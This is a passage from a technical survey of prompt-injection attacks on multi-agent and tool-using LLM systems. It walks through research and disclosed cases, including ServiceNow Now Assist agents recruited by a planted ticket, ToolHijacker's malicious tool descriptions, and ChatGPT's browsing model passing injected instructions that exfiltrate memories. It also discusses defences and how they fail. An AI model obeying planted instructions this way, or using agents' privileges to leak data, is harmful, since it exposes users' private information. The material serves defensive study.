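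They also found that protecting every agent separately can leave the handoffs between them unprotected. Their example used CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees untrusted data. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Text planted in the applicant database passed through a database agent and an orchestrator without changing either one's plan. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

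This was rare in the benchmark, at no more than 0.5% of runs for any model, but every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents took this form. Other multi-agent tests have found higher rates without this protection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that in a six-agent system, 31% of injections passed between agents succeeded, as did 28% of those that spread through the orchestrator.

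### Steering the plan before it runs

In some systems, a planner model writes a new plan for every request. It divides the task into subtasks, assigns them to agents and specifies which agent receives which output. The model's text therefore determines the connections in the graph.

In *FLOWSTEER*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's prompt could bias this plan towards a false conclusion. They first studied normal runs to find which subtasks most influenced the final answer. The attack was a single prompt that combined a persuasive but misleading argument with suggestions for organising the work. They counted it as successful when the final answer agreed with the attacker's false claim.

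On 108 analytical tasks, the attack succeeded 52% to 66% of the time across four models, compared with 12% to 30% for a plain misleading argument. On a second benchmark, the attack succeeded 54% to 63% of the time and the plain argument 5% to 13%. Stating the attacker's goal openly sometimes worked as well as the full attack, especially on the second benchmark's more open-ended tasks.

The suggestions about organisation seem to account for only a small part of the attack's effect. With GPT-4o-mini, the persuasive argument alone succeeded 57% of the time, whether the planner could make a new plan or had to keep the original. Adding the suggestions raised the success rate with that model but slightly lowered it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, suggestions chosen at random worked better than the ones designed for the attack. Keeping the plan fixed is therefore unlikely to be enough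 to stop the attack if the agents still read the misleading argument.

Two existing defences that examine the plan or the agents' messages were inconsistent. One of them, ARGUS, reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 22% in one test but raised it from 64% to 73% in another. Li and colleagues propose FlowGuard, which rewrites the prompt before the planning step to remove pressure to accept a claim or follow a particular structure. Its results were more consistent, but 22% to 46% of attacks still succeeded.

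In these tests the attacker was the user, and an attack counted as successful if it produced a false answer, even if no harmful tool ran. The same thing could happen if a planner read a misleading document, but *FLOWSTEER* didn't test that.

### A ticket that recruited another agent

A disclosed case in ServiceNow's Now Assist, an AI product for tasks such as helpdesk work, began with stored text. The Hacker News reported the case in November 2025, based on research by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni. Now Assist lets agents find each other and share a task without a developer placing them in the same workflow. One component manages the task and delegates parts of it, and another, the orchestrator, searches for a suitable agent.

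In the demonstration that AppOmni describes, only an administrator could use the two agents. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but could not read other people's.

The attack proceeded as follows:

1. The low-privileged user created a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
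2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, which was an ordinary request.
3. The agent read the description and took on an additional task that it had no tools to perform.
4. The orchestrator found the record-editing agent, which could perform it.
5. That agent opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

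The access rules had correctly stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, but they did not stop the record-editing agent, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. In Triedman and colleagues' terms, the trace was legitimate until the first agent read the ticket, and the attacker's text determined the rest. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and send data out by email.

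Three default settings made the connection between the agents possible:

- The available language models supported agent discovery, including the one that Now Assist used by default.
- Now Assist automatically put agents in the same team when a company deployed them to the same channel.
- It marked each agent as discoverable when the company published it.

An administrator could therefore create a path from a ticket-reading agent to a record-editing agent without deciding to connect them. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes a similar, more general path in which text planted in public data leads an orchestrator to request private data and pass it to an agent that sends messages.

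ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks. Agent discovery did work as designed, and customers could change the settings. But the defaults left it to customers to notice a connection that, according to AppOmni, many didn't know existed.

AppOmni sells AgentGuard, a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It demonstrated the attack but gives no evidence of how often such an attack would succeed or whether anyone has used it against a customer. Its main advice, which doesn't depend on AgentGuard, is to require a person to approve the actions of powerful tools, and to divide agents into small teams so that one that reads outsiders' text cannot pass tasks to one that edits records.

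## Tool selection and tool arguments

After the router has picked billing or account handling, the tool selection step decides what the helpdesk assistant will do. The step has four parts:

1. Shortlisting: a retriever compares the task with the description of every available tool and keeps the closest matches.
2. Choosing: the model reads the shortlist and names one tool.
3. Filling in arguments: the model writes the values the tool needs, such as a recipient, an amount or a record number.
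4. Reading the result: the model uses the tool's output to answer or to start again.

The helpdesk has only four tools, so it can skip the first part and put all four descriptions in every prompt. Agents with thousands of tools can't do that. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write the first two parts as

Dₖ = the k descriptions in D most similar to q
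d* = E(q, Dₖ)

Here q is the task, D is the library of tool descriptions, E is the language model and d* is the tool it chooses. The first line applies the helpdesk's ticket search to tool descriptions. An outsider who can add a description to the library can therefore try to get it onto the shortlist, just as they could plant a ticket to try to get it into the prompt.

### What the model knows about a tool

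*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a tool as having four elements: a name, a description, a definition of its arguments, and the function that carries out the task. The model reads the first three but not the function's code. Skills, which are reusable packages that combine tools with instructions for using them, work in much the same way. In the design tested in *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026), the model that picks a skill sees its name, description and declared permissions, but not the workflow the skill will run. If the description is false, the model cannot find out before it chooses.

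This matters little when a company writes all its own tools, as the helpdesk's developers did, but many agents use tools from public collections. The documentation for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, recommends importing whole sets of tools so that the agent can pick among them. Some platforms publish tools without review. Some tools also load their descriptions from the publisher's server, so a description can change after a user has approved the tool.

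*SPA* (2026) treats tool descriptions as a separate route of attack, since they can bias the model before any tool has returned a result. Li, Mallick and colleagues point out in *ACE* that two earlier systems for protecting agents, f-Secure and IsolateGPT, trusted the descriptions and argument definitions of third-party apps.

### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues developed ToolHijacker, an attack that aims to get a malicious tool selected over legitimate ones for one kind of task, such as answering questions about the weather. Unlike the attacker who files a helpdesk ticket, this one can publish a tool on an open platform. The attacker knows which kind of task to target, but not how users will word their requests. The attacker can't see the other tools, the length of the shortlist, the retriever or the model, and can't send test queries to the system.

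The researchers tested eight Llama, Claude and GPT models, all released by 2024, on two public collections of tools. For each collection, they chose seven tasks and prepared 100 differently worded requests per task. They set the shortlist to five tools. The ranges below cover all eight models and two versions of the attack.

| | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tools in the library | 199 | 9,650 |
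| Model chose a correct tool, no attack | 98–100% | 87–98% |
| Malicious tool reached the shortlist | 100% | 95–97% |
| Model chose the malicious tool | 79–100% | 70–96% |

A much larger library gave little protection, even though the attacker added only one tool for each task.

On MetaTool, five kinds of cruder attack using hand-written commands led GPT-4o to choose the malicious tool between 0.4% and 32% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% for ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues explain that these commands had little to do with the task, so the retriever seldom shortlisted the malicious tool. In a test on one task, a tool whose description was written only to match the task always reached the shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it at most 5% of the time.

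The defences tested against ToolHijacker did not solve the problem. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that arrive as data, but the attack still succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time against StruQ and 87% to 97% against SecAlign. The malicious descriptions read like ordinary accounts of what a tool does, with no obvious command for the model to ignore. A detector that checks whether a text distracts a model from a known instruction missed every malicious description. Detectors that look for unnatural wording missed most of them, though each test included only seven malicious descriptions, so the exact detection rates are unreliable.

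These experiments measured which tool the model chose, but not what the tool then did, and they predate current models. Badhe and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 177 real skills, and found that the model's resistance depended heavily on the form of the deception. When a malicious skill was on the shortlist, the model selected it 5% of the time if its description contained a direct command, 46% if it contained invented ratings and endorsements, and 27% if it made misleading claims about the skill's behaviour. Having a model rewrite the descriptions in neutral language before the choice cut the rate to 9% for invented ratings and endorsements and to 0% for misleading claims.

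Protecting the shortlist interfered more with legitimate use. A filter based on simple rules, such as rejecting skills whose instructions contained certain words missing from their descriptions, kept two of four kinds of malicious skill off the shortlist entirely. But it also rejected 158 of the 177 legitimate skills. A suitable skill then appeared among the top five for only 6% of requests, down from between 41% and 64%.

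### Cross-tool harvesting and polluting

A malicious tool can run alongside a legitimate one instead of replacing it. Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools that look like useful companions to a popular tool, so that the agent runs them just before or just after it. The malicious tool can then collect information from the task, such as a user's address, or change the popular tool's input or output. In one test, an agent that was supposed to look up Netflix's share price received the stock symbol for Nike instead.

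To find out how many tools were exposed, the researchers built a scanner called Chord, which writes a companion for each tool and tries it on realistic tasks. They started with 281 tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index frameworks and tested the 66 they could set up and run without paid accounts.

| Outcome | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Agent ran the malicious companion | 50 |
| Companion harvested information | 48 |
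| Companion polluted information | 45 |

The normal use of each of the 50 exposed tools gave a companion a plausible place in the task, and the exposed tools themselves weren't malicious or necessarily faulty. Chord counted a tool as exposed if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts, either before or after the tool, so "three quarters of tools" is not the success rate of a single attempt. In tests of the LangChain companions on different models, GPT-4o ran them 75% of the time before the target tool and 42% of the time after it. The rates were 58% and 21% for GPT-OSS, and 26% and 14% for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, was safer partly because it often failed to identify how the two tools fitted together or wrote calls that didn't work.

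One defence they tested was a tool filter, which removes tools that the user's request doesn't seem to need. On a sample of ten target tools, it reduced the rate at which agents ran a companion before the target from 78% to 67%, and after the target from 73% to 57%. The filter can miss a companion that appears relevant to the task. The other defences had mixed effects, and small differences between them may be due to chance because the test used only ten tools and a few attempts each.

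*ACE*'s planner first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, without seeing any tool descriptions, and a later step matches each part of the plan to an installed tool. A malicious description therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still get its tool chosen for an existing step. Li, Cui and colleagues gave a malicious tool a description that closely resembled a step in the plan for estimating a taxi fare, and the system chose it every time over the legitimate tool.

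### Harm from permitted combinations

Checking each tool separately can also miss harm that requires two tools. The helpdesk assistant may reasonably have permission to read tickets and to send email, but together these permissions let it send a ticket's private contents to a stranger.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such connections on their own. Each of its 150 cases paired a skill that could only look things up with one that could act, for example by changing access rights. An attack counted only if the second skill changed the test environment and acted on the same item that the first had found. This happened in at most 1.7% of runs for any model with either skill alone, but in 34% of runs on average with both skills and a task that did not explicitly instruct the agent to form a harmful chain.

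The rates behind that average varied widely between models: 92% for DeepSeek-V4, 48% for GPT-5.5, 4% for GPT-5.4, 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. The low rates for single skills are also partly a result of the design, because a skill that only looks things up can't change anything.

In another of their tests, a skill that appeared to be a security reviewer approved a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The average installation rate across five models rose from 1% to 84%. The reviewer's output changed how the agent judged the next action, even though the reviewer didn't install anything itself.

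Xie and colleagues write the risk of a particular sequence of skills as

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that harm results if it does. A list of installed skills shows which sequences are possible, but a depends on the model and the task.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Of these, 651 passed a check for dangerous combinations of abilities within a single skill. A scanner still flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, most often reading files and sending data over the network.

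Most of those flags were false alarms. Two language models and a human reviewer examined a sample of 200, and about 18% of all the flags appear to point to real risks. From this, the researchers estimate that roughly 4% of the pairs are risky, but this depends on an assumption about how flags overlap when one pair matches several patterns.

They also asked six models directly to download and run a program, while varying which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair that the scanner had flagged. The flagged pair didn't make the models more willing to carry out an openly harmful request. Xie and colleagues used neutral tasks to test whether agents would connect two skills without such a request, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Some models will refuse to use a dangerous combination, but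 a company that relies on those refusals has to test for them again whenever it changes models.

### Control-flow and data-flow injection

The helpdesk uses only its own developers' tools, so an attacker has to plant text in tickets or web pages. That text can change which tool runs (a control-flow injection) or give the right tool a wrong recipient, amount or record (a data-flow injection). Four requests to the helpdesk illustrate this.

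| Customer's request | Correct call | Call after the injection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a double charge | Send email with an explanation | Update record, changing her login address | Control flow |
| Send last month's invoice | Send email to her address | Send email to a stranger's address | Data flow |
| Credit the duplicate charge | Update record with a $30 credit | Update record with a $300 credit | Data flow |
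| Change her phone number | Update record for her account | Update record for another customer's account | Data flow |

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, gives similar examples from banking. In one, a user asks an agent to check a refund and move the same amount into savings, but planted text makes the agent pay a bill instead. In another, a user wants to split the cost of a team dinner. The agent picks the right tool and the right colleague, but a false entry in the transaction data makes it calculate the wrong amount.

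The false entry in the second example gives the agent wrong information rather than a command. *SPA* points out that data-flow attacks don't need a malicious instruction, because the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still use a bank account number that the attacker supplied. A filter that looks for commands may miss a ticket that only lists the wrong address. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't help either, since the stranger's address is a valid email address.

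Control-flow attacks can also work without a direct command to the agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that reads a misleading guide while looking for help and then runs a harmful script because the guide presents it as part of the solution. In the paper's example of unsafe data flow, a user asks an agent to find a news story and email it to someone. If an attacker wrote the story, the attacker controls the body of the email. The task requires outside text in the email's body argument, so banning all such text from tool calls would make the task impossible.

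### Why a list of allowed tools isn't enough

A common safeguard is to give the assistant a list of tools it may use and have code block everything else. The list must include every tool the user's task needs, or the assistant can't finish the task. It blocks an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that isn't on the list. He and colleagues separate two kinds of attack by whether the attacker needs any tool that the user's task doesn't. The list can't stop attacks that need no extra tool, because it already allows every tool they use.

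In a data-flow injection, every tool in M is also in N, so even the shortest workable list never blocks it.

In a control-flow injection, M includes at least one tool outside N, but that tool may still be in L. The helpdesk's list has to include all four of its tools, because each one is necessary for some customers. The list would stop an attack that needed a fifth tool, such as one for running code, but not the attack that changes a login address, because the helpdesk normally updates records.

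A separate list of allowed tools for each request can give better protection. To explain a double charge, the assistant needs to read tickets, search documents and send a reply, so code could make the update tool unavailable until the customer asks for a change. The system has to set this list before it reads any untrusted text, or a planted ticket could influence it. The system also has to predict which tools the task will require. If the assistant discovers a billing error that it should correct, it will not have the update tool.

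Some attacks could be either type, depending on the definition. Suppose the assistant sends the customer her invoice and then sends a second copy to a stranger. This changes the sequence of calls, so it is a control-flow change by Li, Cui and colleagues' definition, but He and colleagues' test would class it as a data-flow attack because the attacker needed no additional tool. The list of allowed tools permits the second email, although a limit on the number of emails might stop it.

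The two kinds of injection require different protections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that designs such as CaMeL protect the control flow by keeping untrusted data away from the planning model. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the tickets and returns only values, such as an address. The plan to email an invoice then stays the same whatever the tickets contain, but the returned address may still be false. To catch that, the system has to track where each value came from and check its origin before the email tool runs.

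## How an injected instruction survives from step to step

In many chains, one model reads a planted ticket and another calls a tool, sometimes with a third in between. An injected instruction therefore has to survive one or more hand-offs, and at each one a model writes new text that may leave it out.

Suppose the helpdesk's developers add a step that summarises long tickets before tool selection. In one ticket, an attacker complains about a late invoice and also tells the assistant to send copies of invoices to an outside address. The summarising step can treat that instruction in five ways.

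| Outcome | What the summarising step does | What reaches the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Reports only the late invoice | Nothing harmful |
| Paraphrased | Mentions that the ticket asks for copies to go to an outside address | A description of the request, often less forceful than the original |
| Passed on as a fact | Writes that the customer receives invoices at the outside address | A false statement in the assistant's own words |
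| Stored | Saves the summary, including the instruction, in the customer's record | Possibly nothing now, but the instruction may return in a later session |
| Obeyed | Sends the copies if it has an email tool, or tells the next step to send them | A completed action or a direct order |

These outcomes can overlap, since a step can both paraphrase an instruction and store it. The false fact is the hardest to notice because the summary no longer contains a command and appears to come from a trusted part of the system.

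A summary can also do harm by leaving things out. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarise computer logs for security teams. In 96% of cases with the weakest defence, one type of injected text led the model to omit an attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed. None of those summaries explicitly labelled the log as harmless, so a program searching for that label would have missed the problem. Restricting the form of the summary reduced the rate to 38%.

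### Calculating the chance of survival

An instruction that passes through a summary has to get through four stages. A model reads it (exposed), includes it in the text that it saves or hands on (persisted), a later model reads that text (relayed), and a model carries out the instruction (executed). Each stage depends on the one before, so the chance of execution is a product:

Pr(executed) = Pr(exposed) × Pr(persisted | exposed) × Pr(relayed | persisted) × Pr(executed | relayed)

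The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term counts only the runs in which a model read the instruction. The following example uses invented rates for 1,000 customer requests that might bring up the planted ticket.

| Stage | Chance of passing this stage | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns the ticket and the summarising model reads it | 50% | 500 |
| The summary keeps the instruction | 40% | 200 |
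| The tool selection model reads the summary | 90% | 180 |
| The tool selection model carries out the instruction | 50% | 90 |

The attack succeeds in 90 of 1,000 requests, or 9%. If the summarising model kept the instruction 10% of the time instead of 40%, and every other step stayed the same, the success rate would fall to about 2%.

The calculation is exact only if each rate is measured on just the runs where the injection survived the previous stage. Developers may instead have average rates from separate tests of each model, and multiplying those can give a very different answer. Suppose half of all planted tickets use wording that works on both models and the other half use wording that works on neither. Each model would fail 50% of the time in its own test, so multiplying the two rates would predict that 25% of attacks succeed. The actual figure would be 50%, because every ticket that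 got past the first model would also get past the second.

Multiplying averages can also overestimate the risk, because a summary might keep an instruction only in a mild paraphrase that the next model ignores. Testing the steps together and recording how far each attack got addresses both errors.

### Tracking a marker through the chain

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tested the stages together in this way. Each injected instruction contained a random string of characters, called a canary. Wang's software looked for the canary in the text that an agent read, what that agent wrote to memory, what a second agent read from memory, and the arguments of the final tool call. The study covers 950 runs with five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. In every run, the task was to summarise a document and email the result.

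In the main tests, all five models read the injected text every time, so the differences between them arose at later stages. In one test, a two-agent relay, one agent wrote to shared memory and another read from it. The table shows how often the marker got through. The intervals are calculated from the counts with the Wilson method, which Wang also uses.

| Model | Runs in which the marker passed on | 95% interval |
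|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 68–100% |
| DeepSeek | 8 of 8 | 68–100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |

With GPT-5-mini, the marker reached memory, the second agent and the final tool call in 15% of runs each. The same three runs passed all three stages, so the overall success rate was also 15%. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes the stages are independent, would have given about 0.3%.

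Wang also ran a small test with PDFs, with three runs for each combination of models. The results suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on which model wrote the text it reads. When both agents used GPT-4o-mini and the injected text was visible on the page, the marker always reached the second agent, but that agent never acted on it. When DeepSeek wrote to memory instead, GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction in all three runs. Wang suggests this may be because DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini weakened it by paraphrasing.

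Claude Haiku never stored the marker when it was the agent writing to memory, but as the second agent it acted in two of three runs on an instruction that GPT-4o-mini had stored. Wang suggests placing a resistant model wherever one agent writes text for another. Each combination had only three runs, so the interval for Claude Haiku's two-of-three result is 21% to 94%, and Wang treats these findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

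### When a test or defence covers the wrong channel

A model's resistance to injection can also depend on how the instruction arrives. In Wang's main tests, DeepSeek followed none of the 24 injections that came through memory but all 8 that came through tool output. A company that tested only the memory channel would have concluded that the model was resistant.

The defences had a similar problem. Wang tested a filter on what agents write to memory, a detector for malicious instructions, a method called spotlighting that marks outside text as data, and a combination of them. Against each defence, attacks on at least one channel succeeded 100% of the time. The attacks did not adapt to the defences. They succeeded because the defences did not monitor the channel the attacks used.

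In the PDF tests, the detector scanned the queries that the agent sent to its tools, but the injected text arrived in a tool's output. DeepSeek therefore followed the instruction every time, as it had with no defence. The memory filter blocked all 12 attacks because the instruction had to pass through memory to reach the second agent. It couldn't have stopped an instruction that led the first agent to act immediately.

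Some of the PDF attacks used white text that was invisible on the page, like the hidden problem in Howard's algebra quiz. Both invisible and visible text worked every time with DeepSeek. With GPT-4o-mini, invisible text worked in one of three runs and visible text in none.

### Limits of the marker study

A missing marker doesn't prove that a model removed the instruction's meaning. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out about similar markers that rewriting can destroy an exact string and leave the meaning intact. If Claude had dropped the marker but turned the instruction into a false fact, Wang's software would have counted the attack as stopped. The software could also have counted an attack as successful when a model quoted the marker while refusing to act. Wang checked the successful attacks in the main tests by hand and found no such cases.

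The instructions were direct and undisguised, so the results are limited evidence about subtler attacks. The models are also older than many that companies now use, and many of the groups are small.

The number of attacked runs is also unclear. The paper gives 764 as the total number of runs in one place and as the number of attacked runs in another. It gives 428 as the number of attacked runs without a defence, but the groups in its table add up to 412. The abstract of an April 2026 revision of *Kill-Chain Canaries* has the same main results. The large differences between models don't depend on these totals, but small differences in the percentages deserve little weight.

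### Where the instruction enters

A single agent can also pass an instruction from one step to the next, because each tool result stays in its context as it plans the next call. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) studied how much the position of the injected text matters. Rashidi gave ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and tool use, 20 tasks designed around three tool calls each, and varied which tool result contained the injected text. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that takes action.

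The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Tool result containing the injection | Agent read it | Agent followed it after reading it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The success rate is the product of the two preceding columns. For the first result, 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, and for the second, 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. Much of the decline happened because the agent often finished its task before reaching the injected text. The zeros for the fourth and fifth results are weak evidence about longer tasks, since no task in the study required more than three tools.

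When the agent read the injected text, it was also less likely to follow it at later positions. Rashidi suggests that harmless earlier results may keep the agent focused on the user's task. However, only seven runs reached the injection at each of the second and third positions, and those runs involved different kinds of tasks, which could also explain the difference.

The 20% average for the second position combines tasks with very different failure rates. Three of the four file-reading tasks failed there, compared with one of the other 16. An agent that reads files usually has to find a file before it can open it, so it nearly always reaches the second result. The chance of reading the injected text and the chance of following it both depend on the task.

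Twelve of the 18 successful attacks used the first tool result, so cleaning only that result would have covered 67% of them. Rashidi proposes this as a low-overhead defence but did not test it. The 67% figure also depends on the experiment's placing the same number of injections at each position. An attacker who knows that a system cleans only the first result can target the second, where 75% of the file-reading tasks would remain exposed. If the helpdesk first searches for tickets and then opens one, the planted text may well be in the second result. Rashidi therefore recommends cleaning at least the first two results when an agent reads files.

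Rashidi concludes that the position of the injected text mattered more than its style or the number of turns the agent could take. Success rates ranged from 25% to 75% across styles, but with 20 runs per style, the differences could be due to chance. Limits of three, five and seven turns gave nearly identical results.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the injection's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injections at any position, partly because it often avoided using tools. When the injection was in the first tool result, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling a tool, so it never read the injected text. In the other 11, it read the text and ignored it.

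An attack's success rate can be low because the agent fails to do its task. In Wang's PDF tests, GPT-5-mini never opened a PDF, so the attack success rate was zero, and Wang excluded that result from further analysis. Such cases would be easy to spot if studies reported how often the agent read the injected instruction as well as how often it followed it.

### How ChatGPT's browsing model reached the main model

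ChatGPT had a similar weakness where one model passed its output to another. When a user asked about a web page, a separate model called SearchGPT could open the page and report back to ChatGPT. To protect private information, SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, which are details that ChatGPT saves between conversations.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes how its researchers got around the separation in a demonstration:

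1. A user asked ChatGPT to summarise a blog post.
2. SearchGPT read the post and a comment containing planted instructions.
3. It followed them by adding new instructions, meant for ChatGPT, to its summary.
4. The summary became part of the conversation.
5. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the conversation, followed the added instructions and sent private information to the attacker's server.

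ChatGPT treated the instructions as its own part of the conversation. Separating SearchGPT from ChatGPT controlled what SearchGPT could read, but did not limit what SearchGPT's output could lead ChatGPT to do. The shared conversation carried untrusted text to the model with access to private data, whereas CaMeL's planning model never sees such text.

Two other flaws made the attack practical. A display error hid the added instructions from the user, and a link check allowed Microsoft Bing addresses. The attack used those addresses to get data out, similarly to the Copilot attack that Varonis found.

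OpenAI fixed some of the seven vulnerabilities and techniques that Tenable reported, according to both Tenable and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*. Tenable says that it worked with OpenAI on the fixes, but that several of the demonstrations still worked with GPT-5, then the latest model. Neither account identifies which flaws OpenAI fixed or gives a success rate for the attacks.

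### Instructions that remain in memory

An instruction injected into a conversation normally stops having an effect when the user starts a new conversation. Tenable's researchers got around this by having SearchGPT prompt ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory. ChatGPT then included private information in its responses in later conversations too. ChatGPT adds memories to its system prompt, so text from a stranger's comment ended up in the part of the input that normally holds the developer's instructions.

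Tenable's separate advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, lists no fix for this flaw. Tenable sent OpenAI a full report in December 2024 and asked for updates until March 2025, when the advisory's timeline ends. The advisory is therefore weak evidence of whether the flaw still exists.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews known attacks and treats persistence as a separate stage, because it can make a single injection last across sessions. The instruction can persist outside a feature called "memory". A February 2026 essay, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, gives the example of an infected email archive, where an assistant rereads the malicious instruction every time it summarises old messages.

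Storage gives an attack more chances to work. If a stored instruction has a chance p of succeeding in each session, and the sessions are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of following an injected instruction in each session, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 sessions is 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores an instruction once is likely to ignore it again in similar circumstances. The figure could rise if the company changes models or gives the assistant a new tool.

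Stored text is also difficult to remove. If the helpdesk saves a summary of a planted ticket in a customer's record, deleting the ticket does not delete the summary. In a later session, the assistant may treat the summary as the company's own information. Wang proposes storing every memory with the identity of the agent that wrote it and the source it came from. A taint label could then stay with the summary, and an administrator who found a malicious ticket could trace what the assistant had written from it.

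### What current models' test results say about chains

Newer models resist injected instructions much better than older ones, as Peters-Gill and colleagues also found in their tests. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's results from August 2026.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
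|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna versions) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.9–3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by an OpenAI model | About 0.05% |

The two companies used different tests, so these numbers don't show which company's models are safer. But in OpenAI's results, attacks hidden in tool results and documents worked far more often than direct ones. The zero for Claude Opus 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks.

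Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's November system card, which includes a section on prompt injection in agents. In discussing alignment tests, OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

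Some attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security company PromptArmor. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark where that has happened. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such failures, but its result suggests that shorter tests may miss some of them.

The success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated software through a graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

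These attempts were clearly not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, but more than a fifth had still failed after 200. Some attacks or situations must have been much easier for the model to resist than others. A single average would not show this variation, as is the case for Rashidi's file-reading tasks.

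A single success rate also doesn't show what happens at each hand-off. A model that resists an instruction on a web page may still follow it when another agent passes it on, as Claude Haiku did in Wang's small test. The rate doesn't show how often a model turns an injected instruction into a false fact that a later step uses, either.

A chain may also give the same text several chances to cause harm. Suppose four steps each read a planted ticket, and each has a 3% chance of causing the attacker's chosen action. If their failures were independent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. If all four used the same model and failed on the same tickets, the risk would stay near 3%. Developers can't tell from the model's published success rate which figure is closer, so they would need to test the whole chain.

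## Why policy checks inside the chain fail

A policy check, such as the helpdesk's "allow" or "block" step, applies a rule to every proposed action but can still miss harmful ones. The rule may be only a sentence in a prompt, which the model doesn't always follow. The check may receive a summary that leaves out what made the original text dangerous. Or an earlier routing step may have chosen a policy meant for a different kind of request.

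### Rules that exist only in a prompt

Suppose the helpdesk's prompt includes the sentence "Never send account details to an address that isn't on the customer's account." This probably makes a forbidden email less likely, but if the model writes the call anyway, no other part of the software stops it.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and argues against relying on it. She divides policies by how precisely developers can define the rule and how firmly the software can enforce it. A definition can be strict, as in a formal access-control language, or fuzzy, as in an instruction not to flatter the user. Enforcement can be hard, where code gives a deterministic verdict, or soft, where a model gives a verdict that may vary.

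| Rule | Enforcement | Baracaldo's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as who may delete a database | Code outside the model | Suitable |
| Fuzzy, such as avoiding flattery | A model | Suitable, because no deterministic method exists |
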